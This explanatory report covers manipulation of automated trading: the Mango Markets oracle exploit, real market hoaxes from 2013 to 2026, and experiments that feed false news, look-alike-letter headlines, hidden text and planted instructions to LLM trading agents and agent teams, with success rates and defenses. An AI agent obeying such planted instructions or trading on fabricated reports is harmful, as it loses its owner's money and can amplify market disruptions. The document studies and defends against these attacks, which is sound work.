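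Such programs run on a blockchain and lend cryptocurrency without a person approving each loan. The borrower deposits other crypto assets as collateral, and the program needs to know what they are worth. It gets the figure from a price oracle, a service that collects prices from exchanges and passes them to the program. A simple rule for the size of a loan is:

maximum loan = units deposited × oracle price × lending fraction

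Suppose a program lends up to half the value of the collateral. It lends $20,000 against a million tokens priced at 4 cents each. If somebody pushes the price to 40 cents, it lends $200,000 against the same tokens. A borrower who takes the money and lets the price fall back has no reason to repay, and the lenders are left with collateral worth $40,000. The scheme is profitable if raising the price costs less than the extra loan, which is most likely for a token that few people trade.

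In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the token of the crypto trading and lending platform Mango Markets, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that part of the trading took place on an outside exchange, AscendEX. Eisenberg then used contracts whose value followed the token's price as collateral to borrow about $110 million in crypto that belonged to Mango's other users.

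Eisenberg described his actions as a legal trading strategy and kept part of the money under a settlement that Mango's members had voted on. Mango later sued him for $47 million. His lawyers replied that the vote had settled the matter, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*.

In 2024 a jury found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (Blockworks, *Crypto trader convicted in $110M Mango Markets fraud trial*). In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the commodities fraud and manipulation convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025).

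The commodities convictions failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. To tie the case to New York, they had argued that people in Manhattan who worked for a vendor to AscendEX helped identify the manipulation, and that an investor in Poughkeepsie could not withdraw tokens. Venable notes that the judge considered neither an essential part of the crime. The ruling leaves open whether Eisenberg's trading was manipulation.

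The wire fraud acquittal bears more directly on false prices. The judge found that Mango had no terms of service and did not make borrowers promise to repay. He also accepted that the platform had automatically measured the actual value of the collateral, so Eisenberg had made no false statement to it. On this view, the oracle was correct because it reported a price at which trades had taken place. Timber Hill's software had also responded to real trades, although the Norwegian court acquitted the traders in that case for different reasons.

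Under the ruling, a trade can still be unlawful even if software permits it. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the trading on other platforms by its effect on the broader market, regardless of what Mango's software allowed. Prosecutors have appealed, arguing in a brief of December 22, 2025 that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. The appeal appears to have been undecided as of early December 2026. When DL News reported on it, Eisenberg was serving four years in prison for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him over Mango.

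An oracle can make this attack more expensive by averaging prices over time. If a price rises tenfold for 20 minutes, its 24-hour average rises by only 12.5%. But an averaged price responds slowly to a real collapse, so the program would lend too much against a token that had become nearly worthless.

### Easier ways to use the same access

Eisenberg did not need to break into anything, but an attacker who wants to alter a broker's price feed usually does. An attacker with that access may have better options, such as trading from customers' accounts to push up the price of a share they already own, or stealing unpublished information. Nehemya and colleagues report that hackers have done both, and have also spread false news, but they cite no real case of an altered price feed. A dishonest broker can cheat customers in older ways, such as buying ahead of their orders. Rizvani, Apruzzese and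 Laskov acknowledge that real attackers often prefer simpler, cheaper methods.

An attacker with the same access can do more damage elsewhere in the system. Yan and colleagues falsified one agent's record of its holdings so that it always showed the agent owning a certain share. The agent kept selling that share and built up an enormous short position in a rising market, and its $5,000 shrank to $1,929. By the definitions used here, that agent was hacked, not misled. The same kind of tampering raised another agent's return from 7.8% to 9.8%, because that agent kept buying a share that went up.

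It is also unclear how an attacker would make money from an altered feed. The victim's losses go to whoever takes the other side of its trades, and in a busy market this will rarely be the attacker. To profit reliably, the attacker would need many programs to trade the same way and move the price. That would mean corrupting the feed of a broker with many automated customers whose programs respond alike.

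An attacker would alter the price feed mainly because the change is hard to notice. When an attacker trades through hacked accounts, customers complain about trades they did not make, and the accounts show unfamiliar logins. When the feed is altered, the victims' own programs place every order, and a price difference of three cents looks like a routine error. Hofweber and colleagues regard breaking into a firm as the obvious but heavily defended route. They propose that an attacker could instead trade to move real prices, and they expect the attacker to lose money on those trades.

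The objection is convincing for large brokers and professional firms, where a break-in is difficult and gives access to more valuable things than prices. It is weaker for people who supply data but cannot place orders or withdraw money from anyone's account, such as an employee of a data vendor or the operator of a free price tool for AI agents. False data may be their only way to exploit a customer's program.

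## Hoaxes and false reports that moved real markets

Spreading a false news report requires no access to a price feed or even a brokerage account. If enough people and automated systems trade on the report, the real price moves. This has happened several times. Exchange records show the effect minute by minute, but they are much less useful for determining how much of the trading was automated.

### The Associated Press tweet, 2013

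At 1:07 p.m. New York time on April 23, 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Other users repeated the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014).

Until then, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had been up 1% at 1,578, the Press Herald reported. According to Brown's blog post *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, which is based on trading charts, the selling began about two minutes after the tweet. Futures contracts that track the index then lost about 16 points, or 1%, in two to three minutes. The Associated Press quickly announced that the report was false, and six minutes after the tweet the futures were back where they had started.

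Reuters estimated that the fall took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, according to KQED. That figure covers every share in the index, but hardly any of them were traded in those minutes. An investor who sold shares at 1% below the earlier price received $10,000 less for every $1 million the shares had been worth.

Commentators immediately blamed computers. In Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, Joe Saluzzi, a broker and long-standing critic of high-speed trading, argued that people would not have reacted this way. Scientific American repeated a Wall Street Journal report that algorithms scanning the news had treated the tweet as true. Some probably did, but neither article includes a count of the orders from such programs.

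The timing also leaves unclear whether programs that read tweets started the fall. Such programs can send an order in well under a second, so a two-minute delay is odd if they started it. Two minutes is long enough for people to read the message and sell, or for software to wait until thousands of users had repeated it. But the delay is uncertain, because the Press Herald reported that the tweet appeared at 1:08 and shares fell immediately. Once prices were falling, programs that follow trends would also have sold without reading any news.

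The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. In March 2016 the US Justice Department announced charges against two alleged members, Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar. The charges included conspiring to commit a hoax about a terrorist attack, but not market manipulation. The FBI believed both men were in Syria and offered $100,000 for information leading to the arrest of each. A third man, Peter Romar, pleaded guilty that year to charges over a related extortion scheme. None of this suggests the hackers had bet on a fall in share prices, and they may not have had the market in mind.

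### The Vinci press release, 2016

The next hoaxer did not hack anybody. On November 22, 2016, news agencies received an email that appeared to come from Vinci, a large French construction group. It announced that an internal audit had found serious accounting irregularities, that Vinci would report a loss, and that the company had dismissed its finance director. The AMF's *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), a ruling by France's markets regulator against the news agency Bloomberg, contains a timeline of the afternoon:

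| Paris time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | Bloomberg and other agencies receive the release |
| 16:06:04 | Bloomberg publishes the first of ten headlines, all out by 16:07 |
| 16:08 | A colleague who used to cover Vinci warns the two journalists of an earlier fake, from 2014 |
| 16:10 | Bloomberg reaches a Vinci spokesman, who denies the story |
| 16:14:07 to 16:16:32 | Bloomberg deletes the headlines and publishes five corrections |
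| 16:27 | A second email arrives, also from an impostor, calling the first one a fake |
| 17:02 | Vinci publishes a denial on its own website |

Vinci's shares fell 18.28% in the eight minutes after the first headline. They recovered most of this once the denials appeared and closed down 3.78%, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021). Some of the remaining loss may have had other causes.

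Euronext, the Paris exchange, automatically paused trading in a share when its price moved by 10%. It paused trading in Vinci twice as the price fell and once as it rose, according to a later notice from the AMF, which asked Euronext to consider a lower threshold and a longer minimum pause. But a pause on one exchange does not stop trading on others. Iriri and Veryzhenko (2025), in *Regulating Financial Market Technologies*, found that traders moved to two rival venues, Bats and Chi-X, while Euronext had halted the share. Shares in related companies also fell, and no pause applied to them.

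The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million for reporting a fake Vinci press release. Under European law, spreading false information is market manipulation if the person responsible knew or should have known it was false. Bloomberg argued that the release looked genuine because it was neatly laid out and named Vinci's real executives and auditors. It said the only clues were a wrong web domain and an unfamiliar mobile number, which only an expert on Vinci would have spotted.

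The regulator replied that the journalists could not have been reassured by details they had not read. The release was 590 words long, and the first headline went out about a minute after it arrived. News this serious, sent while the exchange was open, called for more care than usual.

Bloomberg also blamed the two journalists for breaking its rules. Its software flagged emails from unknown senders, but investigators found that it recognised the addresses of only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index. Vinci was not among them, so a genuine Vinci release would have set off the same warning, which a journalist could dismiss with one click. Bloomberg did not punish the pair severely. It cut their bonuses by €1,500 and €1,000, and one of them got a raise.

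In 2021 the Paris appeals court reduced Bloomberg's fine to €3 million but upheld the finding against it. The court rejected Bloomberg's argument that journalists are liable only if they profit from false news or intend to mislead the market. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the reduced fine in its *Ruling of the Commercial, Financial and Economic Chamber* (2024). Nobody has identified the hoaxer, and prosecutors closed their inquiry without charges, so Bloomberg's fine for passing on the false report is the only known penalty.

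Dow Jones, like Bloomberg, published the story at 16:06, according to Actu-Juridique (2017). The French agency AFP received the same release and did not fall for it, even though the five reporters on its desk handled 500 releases a day, as Actu-Juridique noted in an earlier article. So it was possible to catch the fake under time pressure.

### The Pentagon image, 2023

On May 22, 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter as a photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon. It was probably AI-generated. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called it possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market.

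The first known post of the fake Pentagon explosion image appeared at 10:06 a.m., and share prices had fallen by 10:10, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023). The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3%. Gold and US government bonds, which investors buy when they are frightened, rose briefly, according to Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. The Express Tribune reports a smaller fall of 0.15%, with the index back above its previous close by 10:11.

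A 0.3% fall in an index worth roughly $35 trillion is about $105 billion, far less than the $500 billion swing claimed in a widely shared Twitter post. The picture may not have caused all of this fall, since the index often moves by a few tenths of a percent for no obvious reason. Snopes wrote only that the picture "may have caused" the dip. Gold and bonds rose at the same time, which makes a scare more likely, but does not show whether people or programs reacted to the picture.

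The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, according to PolitiFact (2023). If The Express Tribune's timing is right, the market had recovered well before that. Traders could have noticed that no reporter at the Pentagon had mentioned a blast, or that the building in the picture was not the Pentagon.

### A mistaken headline and an open fiction

A false report can move prices even when no attacker is known. On April 7, 2025, share prices were falling because of new American tariffs. At about 8:30 a.m., a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide. By 10:11 a.m., his reply had become a false headline on X that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

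NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025) traces the false tariff headline from an account with about 1,100 followers to one with more than 850,000 a couple of minutes later. CNBC repeated it at about 10:14, and Reuters published a story based on CNBC's headline at 10:20, according to NBC News. The White House denied the claim. CNBC corrected itself within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact, and Reuters withdrew its story. The value of American shares had swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18.

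This swing began three minutes before the earliest known post. The person behind the small account wrote that trading desks had been sending the headline around since 10:09, but NBC News could not confirm this claim. Prices may also have started to rise for another reason. CNBC mentioned the headline partly to explain why prices were jumping, so the rise itself helped to spread the false report. The account holder said publicly that they had traded on the swing, but this does not show that they invented the headline.

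The most detailed data on that morning come from *Order Flow Imbalances and Amplification of Price Movements* (Dobrev, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a note by Federal Reserve economists that examines futures on ten-year US government bonds second by second. In the five minutes after the rumor, trading volume was about ten times normal. The price dropped sharply as sellers outnumbered buyers, then recovered over about 15 minutes.

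Two days later, on April 9, Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries. Volume rose about eightfold, but the immediate change in the price of the bond futures was much smaller than after the false report. The Federal Reserve data show that this was because bursts of buying and selling largely cancelled out on April 9, while the gap between them was two to three times as large on April 7. This fits the price-impact formula, in which the price responds to net order flow, not volume.

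On a Sunday in February 2026, Citrini Research, an American investment research firm, published an openly fictional essay written as a memo from June 2028. The memo looked back on a crisis in which AI had put many people out of work and share prices had collapsed. The firm labelled the essay a scenario and not a prediction. The next day the S&P 500 fell by about 1%, and shares in some of the companies named in the essay fell further.

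The essay contributed to the sell-off, but investors were also worried about new tariffs, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. The exchanges were closed when it came out, so there is no minute-by-minute reaction to examine. There was also no false claim to deny. Investors who sold may have been persuaded by the argument, in which case they had no reason to buy back an hour later. An AI trading agent that saw only an extract could have mistaken the invented figures for real ones, but no evidence has emerged that any did.

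### Trusted, checkable and soon denied

| Episode | Largest move | How long it took | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press tweet | S&P 500 down 1% | 2 to 3 minutes | 6 minutes after the tweet |
| Vinci release | Vinci down 18.28% | 8 minutes | Mostly by the close |
| Pentagon image | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | About 4 minutes | Within minutes |
| Tariff headline | $2.4 trillion swing in US shares | 10 minutes | Under half an hour |

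In three of these four cases, the false claim reached traders through a source they had good reason to trust (the Associated Press, Bloomberg, or CNBC and Reuters). The Pentagon image had the smallest effect, and it spread mainly through accounts that had paid for a blue check mark and through the Russian state broadcaster RT. This pattern would fit with traders weighing a report by who published it, but four cases are too few to prove it, especially since traders were much more nervous in April 2025 than in May 2023. A fake press release about the American company Emulex in 2000 and a false post from the SEC's hacked account in 2024 also appeared to come from trusted sources.

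These episodes suggest that waiting for a second outlet to confirm a report, one of the safeguards Wang and Saxena looked for in academic trading agents, gives little protection. Bloomberg and Dow Jones both carried the Vinci story within about a minute of receiving it, so a program that waited for two sources would have sold almost as early as one that acted on the first. By 10:20 on April 7, both CNBC and Reuters had carried the tariff headline, but Reuters was relying on CNBC, so its report was not independent confirmation.

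Checking the original claim would have worked better. Bloomberg needed about two minutes to find the wrong domain and reach Vinci's spokesman, and Hassett's interview was on video. But if the Vinci release had been true, a program that spent two minutes checking would have sold at a much lower price than one that sold immediately. A trader who expects most alarming headlines to be true may therefore lose more by checking than by occasionally falling for a fake.

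The quick recoveries may also make markets seem more resilient to hoaxes than they are. A hoax becomes famous when somebody exposes it, and exposing it is easiest when a spokesman can deny the claim within minutes. A false rumor that a bank is short of money would be much harder to refute, because the bank would deny it even if it were true. The episode described in the AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) was short because the White House could say what it was and was not considering.

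### How much of the trading was automated

A public record of trades usually gives the time, price and number of shares, but not whether a person or a program made the trade, or why. If the record shows a sale of 500 shares at $49.60 two minutes after a false report, the seller may have been a program that read the report, one that reacted only to the falling price, or a person at a keyboard. It may also have been a broker's computer carrying out a customer's weeks-old instruction to sell if the price fell below $49.70.

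A high automated percentage of trading volume would not show that the hoax had misled automated systems, because every trade has both a buyer and a seller. If frightened people sell 10,000 shares to automated market makers, software accounts for half of the trading but none of the panic selling.

Researchers need data that identify the type of trader behind each order. According to *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017), the German exchange Xetra had an indicator of algorithmic trading, but American markets had no equivalent. The AMF's *Study of the behaviour of high-frequency traders on Euronext Paris* (2017) covers large French shares from November 2015 to July 2016, shortly before the Vinci hoax. High-frequency traders supplied on average 80% of the shares available at the three best prices in the order book, as reported in The Trade's *HFT supports liquidity in times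 of market stability*.

Software was therefore probably on the buying side of many of the first trades after the fake release four months later. But the figure covers waiting orders, not completed trades, and does not show who was selling. Iriri and Veryzhenko describe the reaction to the release as herd-like, but both people and programs can behave that way.

Studies of sudden price falls unrelated to hoaxes come closer to an answer. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity* (2026) uses 2013 data on large French shares that mark whether each order came from a high-frequency trader and whether that trader was acting under a market-making agreement with the exchange. When a crash hit several shares at once, these market makers stopped supporting prices and began to sell, and slower traders bought instead. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined crashes lasting a second and a half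 in 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010. They call the role of high-frequency traders ambiguous, but by one of their measures, these traders made extreme falls worse, which contradicts an earlier study.

Both studies separate high-frequency traders from all other traders. The second group includes a lot of slower software, such as programs that sell a pension fund's shares gradually, so the split understates automated trading. The split also does not show which programs, if any, had read the news.

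No published study appears to have measured the automated share of trading in any of the five episodes. Vinci is the most promising case for such a study, because markings like those in the 2013 French data would at least show how much of the selling came from high-frequency firms. For the others, the claim that machines did the trading rests on the speed of the move and the opinions of market professionals. Trading data may not reveal that a false report was circulating. In a theoretical model, Herzing and Muck (2025) show that contradictory false reports can cancel each other out and leave little trace in the price.

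## Experiments that feed false news to AI trading agents

After a real hoax, it is hard to tell which sellers had read the false report. An experiment avoids this problem. Researchers give a trading agent the same prices and news twice, add a false item the second time, and compare the two decisions. They usually report the attack success rate:

attack success rate = trials in which the false input changed the decision / all trials

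In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena count a decision as changed if the agent switches between buying, selling and doing nothing, or trades a different number of shares. If an agent drops a planned purchase after reading a false report, the attack therefore counts as a success, whether or not the purchase would have made money.

### Instructions and false facts

An agent that resists prompt injection may still trade on false news, such as a report that a company's chief executive has been arrested. Developers train models not to follow commands planted in the material they read, and such commands also conflict with the owner's instructions. But an agent that trades on a false report is following its owner's instructions to trade on news.

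In October 2026, Wang and Saxena compared false information with planted instructions in a study of about 10,000 decisions. Their GPT-4o-mini agent received daily prices, technical indicators and news for 15 American shares, including Apple, Tesla and ExxonMobil. They wrote 25 pieces of false information and tried each one ten times on every share, for a total of 3,750 trials. Another 3,000 trials used 20 planted instructions. The remaining trials varied the faked event, the wording, the model and other conditions.

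False information changed 62% of decisions and instructions changed 14%. None of 150 decisions changed when the researchers repeated them without adding anything, so random variation in the model's answers does not explain the result. Invented facts changed the most decisions (79%), followed by fake panels of technical indicators (65%), claims that several sources agreed (62%), one-sided selections of evidence (53%) and vague statements about market mood (51%). The most effective type of instruction, which claimed authority over the agent, changed 23%.

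The gap is slightly exaggerated, because in a quarter of the instruction trials the instruction was to misuse tools that the agent did not have. Without those trials, the rate for instructions is 16%. The rate also varied widely between shares. Instructions never worked for Apple but changed about half of the decisions for Amazon and for Nebius, a data-center company. Nobody had tuned the 20 instructions to this agent, so a skilled attacker might do better.

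### Credible wording and the agent's position

Two of the invented facts changed the decision for all 15 shares in all ten repetitions. One was the arrest of a chief executive, and the other was the resignation of a finance director who had admitted inflating revenue. When the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent tone from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the claim was the same. Describing reports as unconfirmed lowered success by 60% to 80%.

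Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility instead of evidence. This part of the study is much smaller than the main comparison, with one share for each basic report and five repetitions. Giving less weight to a claim without a source is also sensible, but a liar can easily name a source, and the agent could not check it.

The subject of the fake news also mattered. A rumor about export controls succeeded in 87% of trials, and a report of an SEC investigation in 29%. False good news worked better than false bad news. Invented earnings above expectations changed 71% of decisions, and invented earnings below expectations changed 22%. The agent mostly owned no shares and planned no trade, so good news gave it a reason to buy, while after bad news it often still did nothing. When a faked event changed the decision, the agent made the trade the attacker wanted in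 87% of cases. In most of the other cases, it cancelled a purchase but did not bet that the price would fall.

How well some fakes worked depended heavily on what the agent had already planned. A false indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned no trade, but only 12% when it had planned to buy, because the genuine indicators already supported the purchase. Invented facts changed 69% of decisions when no trade was planned and 100% when the agent had planned to buy. The success rate was zero for shares the agent already owned, because it had already decided to sell them, so this result does not show that the agent was safe.

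One possible precaution, a cautious trading mode, cut the attack's average success rate to 28%, compared with 70% in an aggressive mode, but it protected only three of the five shares tested. Another, mixing the false item with up to 240 other headlines, had no effect. The agent did check which company a report was about, and news that named a different company changed only 7% of its decisions.

### Larger models and teams of agents

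In most of these tests, the false item came at the end of the news, under a label that marked it as adversarial. No real attacker would add such a label, so the researchers also took the 12 false items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini and showed them to four models as ordinary headlines.

| Model | Decisions changed, labelled fake | Decisions changed, ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
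| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test that used only labelled fakes.

Larger models were somewhat harder to mislead. Five of the strongest attacks, all labelled, changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of those of GPT-5, a reasoning model. GPT-4o was never misled by the fake indicators or the claims of agreement, which contradicted figures in its input, but it acted on invented facts 93% of the time. GPT-5 did so 43% of the time, often for the three shares it owned but never for the two it did not. An agent that cannot check a credible report of a chief executive's arrest may be right to sell the share, in which case a more intelligent model would sell it too.

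The researchers also had several agents divide the work, and used GPT-4o-mini's decisions on eight stocks for comparison. These success rates count only switches between buying, selling and doing nothing.

| Design | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and trades | 75% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
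| Central aggregator | Three analysts report to an aggregator, which sends a summary to a trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views for two rounds, then a trader reads the discussion | 74% |

The false story appeared in the agents' internal messages in every run of all three team designs. In the design with a central aggregator, the story reached the trader as one doubtful point among the analysts' findings. In the debate design, the analysts repeated it to each other until it looked like a consensus.

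The aggregator's 9% may overstate its resistance to fake news, because a team that rarely trades has few decisions for a fake to change. Wang and Saxena recalculated the rates using each team's own decisions without an attack, and got 10% for the aggregator, 31% for the chain and 84% for the debate. This check is weak because the aggregator team, like the single agent, traded only one of the eight shares on ordinary news. They also measured false alarms on ordinary news but not on alarming reports that were true, so a team that ignores nine out of ten convincing fakes may ignore just as many true reports of the same kind.

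### Headlines altered invisibly

The idea of misleading a trading model with text is older than AI trading agents. Xie, Wang and colleagues (*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, 2022) attacked three earlier prediction models that read tweets. They added a single retweet that differed by one word from a genuine tweet, and used the models' internal calculations to choose the word. This reversed 12% to 20% of the predictions that had been correct, while a random change reversed 5% to 12%. In a two-year simulation with one of the models, an investor's $10,000 shrank to $4,300 with the attack and to $7,500 without it.

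In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines in a way that human readers could not see. Their trading system combined an LSTM's price forecasts with headline sentiment scores from FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text. In a 14-month simulation starting in February 2024, the system earned 19.2% trading shares in ten large American companies, compared with 7.9% without news.

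One attack replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet. The software failed to connect 99% of the altered headlines with the company, so the attack hid news from the software rather than feeding it false news. The other attack added negative words as hidden text on the web page, which reversed the score of 66% of headlines. Both attacks require the ability to change a published headline, whereas the attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* can only post on public channels.

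Each trial altered the headlines about one company on one day. In the worst case, Tesla on February 28, 2024, either attack cut the final return by 17.7 percentage points, to about 1.5%. The paper's tables show total returns over 14 months, although its abstract describes this drop as a reduction in annual returns. The average loss was 3.7 points for the look-alike letters and 3.2 for the hidden words. An attacker would have trouble choosing the day, since look-alike letters in Nvidia's headlines on February 29 raised the return by 4.6 points. The same researchers' single-day attacks on price data were just as hard to control.

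Of ten language models that the researchers tested in the system, OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. The look-alike letters changed its return by only 0.5 percentage points on average, because it still recognized most of the companies. But without an attack, o3 earned 16.8%, 2.4 percentage points less than FinBERT. Assuming every change to o3's return was a loss, FinBERT would be more profitable unless the system's owner expected such an attack in about three out of four 14-month periods.

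A simpler remedy is to clean the text with a program that restores the original letters. The researchers wrote one that takes less than a tenth of a second per headline, and it stopped their own attack every time. But attackers can find other look-alikes, and some symbols that resemble letters have legitimate uses. The researchers also surveyed 27 finance professionals, and 24 considered it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade.

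### Where the experiments disagree

Other studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different kinds of damage. *TradeTrap* (Yan and colleagues) replaced the news and social media posts that an agent read, as well as attacking its tools and records, as described earlier. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents with data from the first quarter of 2026. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traced negative posts about Apple through agent teams with several different designs. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to Bitcoin news and used the agent's reactions to improve later fakes.

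| Experiment | What the attacker controls | What the researchers measured | Result for false news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | The agent's news and social media feeds | One-month return on about 100 shares | 5.3%, compared with 11.6% with true news |
| Na and colleagues | A tenth of the articles or posts, or one agent's instructions | Share of decisions moved to the trade the attacker wanted | 19% to 22% |
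| Sua and colleagues | 15% to 75% of the posts the agent reads | Change in forecasts and in one-month return | Return 5 to 6 points lower for a single agent |
| Liu and colleagues | News items and part of the agent's instructions | Share of 60 daily decisions that changed | 27% |

The success rates are not directly comparable because Na and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent switches to the trade the attacker wanted. This is a stricter test than counting any change of trade.

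The results for instructions also differ from Wang and Saxena's. Instructions hidden in social media posts changed 24% to 30% of decisions, about as many as false news did. One possible reason is that the agents work in a team. When an analyst agent obeys a planted instruction and recommends selling, the other agents treat the recommendation as a teammate's opinion rather than an outsider's instruction. The two studies also used different texts, and neither tried to find the most effective ones. There is therefore good evidence that one simple agent resists instructions, but not that agents in general do.

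An attacker who can rewrite the agent's instructions is much more dangerous than one who can only feed it false news. When Yan and colleagues rewrote them, the number of trades rose from 47 to 391 and the monthly return fell from 7.8% to 0.9%. Na and colleagues took over the risk manager, which made the final decision in one of their teams, and got the trade they wanted in more than 95% of cases. Both groups hacked the system rather than misleading it. Liu and colleagues also did this in part of their attack, but their success rate fell only from 27% to 23% when they left the agent's instructions alone.

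The studies also differ on central control. With GPT-4.1, Na and colleagues often found that a central decision-maker was the weakest design, whereas a central aggregator was the strongest in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. This may be partly because Na and colleagues' central agent made the trading decision itself, while Wang and Saxena's aggregator passed a summary to a separate trader.

When three AI analysts decided by majority vote, misleading one of them with false news moved 44% of decisions to buying but only 0.7% to selling. On many days one of the other two analysts already voted to buy, so the misled analyst's vote made a majority. The other analysts seldom voted to sell, so a misled analyst that did was usually outvoted.

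Sua and colleagues had more success with designs that separate opposing views. When one coordinator looked for reasons to buy and another for reasons to sell, persistent negative posts lowered the return by at most 1.3 points, compared with 4.4 points for an ordinary coordinator. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did not consistently harm the ordinary design.

Yan and colleagues also suggest that following a fixed sequence of analysis steps partly protects an agent, because one such agent earned 5.8% despite the false news. But they do not report what it earned with true news, and in their other tests the same kind of agent earned only about 1% without an attack, so the 5.8% does not show that the steps protected it.

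### Changed decisions and lost money

An attack can succeed often and still cause little loss. Na and colleagues calculated how much each changed decision altered the final value of a $100,000 account. For the attack on the risk manager, which almost always worked, the typical change was zero. The account could only buy shares or sell those it owned, so an order to sell had no effect when it owned none.

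Some attacks increased the victim's returns. Liu and colleagues' Bitcoin agent earned 23.5% without an attack and 22.3% under their attack. Under three rival attack methods, which changed fewer of its decisions, it earned between 40% and 53%. Wang and Saxena simulated a two-month campaign of false good news about six shares, with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 of borrowing in each account. The attacker controlled the trades but not later share prices, and on average the victims finished $1,309 richer than without the attack, mostly because of a gain of $4,904 on the memory-chip maker Micron. A campaign of false bad news cost them $309 on average.

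All these experiments used past prices, which the agents' trades could not affect. A company's share price usually moves at once if its chief executive has really been arrested, but in these experiments a fake report leaves the recorded price unchanged. An agent that watched prices closely could therefore learn to distrust dramatic reports that were followed by no price reaction. In a real market, other misled traders might cause a fall that seems to confirm the report, and only a simulation of the whole market can include that effect.

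Testing on old prices is also a problem because a model may have learned from its training data what happened next. Sua and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, on Apple's share prices from November 2021. Na and colleagues avoided this problem by using only data from after their models were trained.

None of the experiments tested the strongest models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Wang and Saxena chose mostly small models because they are fast and cheap, and because news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes. That choice makes sense for an agent that must trade quickly on headlines, but less so for a leading chatbot that a customer connects to a brokerage account to check the portfolio once a day. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena list success rates against current frontier models for prompt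 injection, but not for false facts. A newer model with web access might look for confirmation before trading, which the agent in *Fake News, Real Crashes* could not do because it had no tools.

### Filters, second sources and size limits

A filter that reads only the text can catch planted instructions, hidden words and look-alike letters, because genuine news seldom contains them. A well-written false report contains none of these and can have exactly the same wording as a true one. The filter has no way to check whether the event happened, so any rule that blocks the false report would also block a true report with the same wording.

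Suppose an agent receives 1,000 alarming reports, of which 20 are convincing fakes. If the filter cannot tell the fakes from the true reports, a setting strict enough to block 18 fakes will also block about 882 of the 980 true reports, which is little better than switching off the news. Wang and Saxena therefore want developers to report how many attacks a defense stops at a fixed rate of false alarms on real news.

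A better defense needs information from outside the text. Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent prices and what had followed similar periods in the past. The number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11 out of 60, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. *TrustTrade* (2026) describes a system that scores the credibility of its sources and gives more weight to those that agree. Such scores should help more against an unknown account than against a news agency's hijacked account.

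The agent could also require a signed company announcement or an official filing. A signature proves who sent a statement but not that it is true, and genuine early reports often come from people who cannot sign for the company. Confirmation from a second outlet is easier to get, but it helps only if that outlet checked the story independently, as the Vinci and tariff reports showed. Wang and Saxena recommend independent confirmation but did not test it.

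They also did not measure how long these checks take. Their aggregator design needs at least three model calls in a row (analysts, aggregator, trader), while a single agent needs one. If each call took three seconds, a decision would take nine seconds instead of three. That is too slow for anyone competing to trade first on a headline, but hardly matters to an investor who trades once a day. Waiting for a company spokesman to respond, as in the Vinci case, takes minutes.

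A fixed limit on the size of a trade causes almost no delay, because ordinary code can apply it immediately, but it also reduces how much the agent can save by selling when a report is true. Suppose the agent that holds 1,000 shares at $50.00 can sell at $49.60 when an alarming report appears. If the report is false and the price returns to $50.00, selling everything costs $400, while a limit of 100 shares reduces the loss to $40. If the report is true and the price falls to $45.00 by the time a second source confirms it, selling everything when the report appeared would have saved $4,600, while selling 100 shares would have saved only $460.

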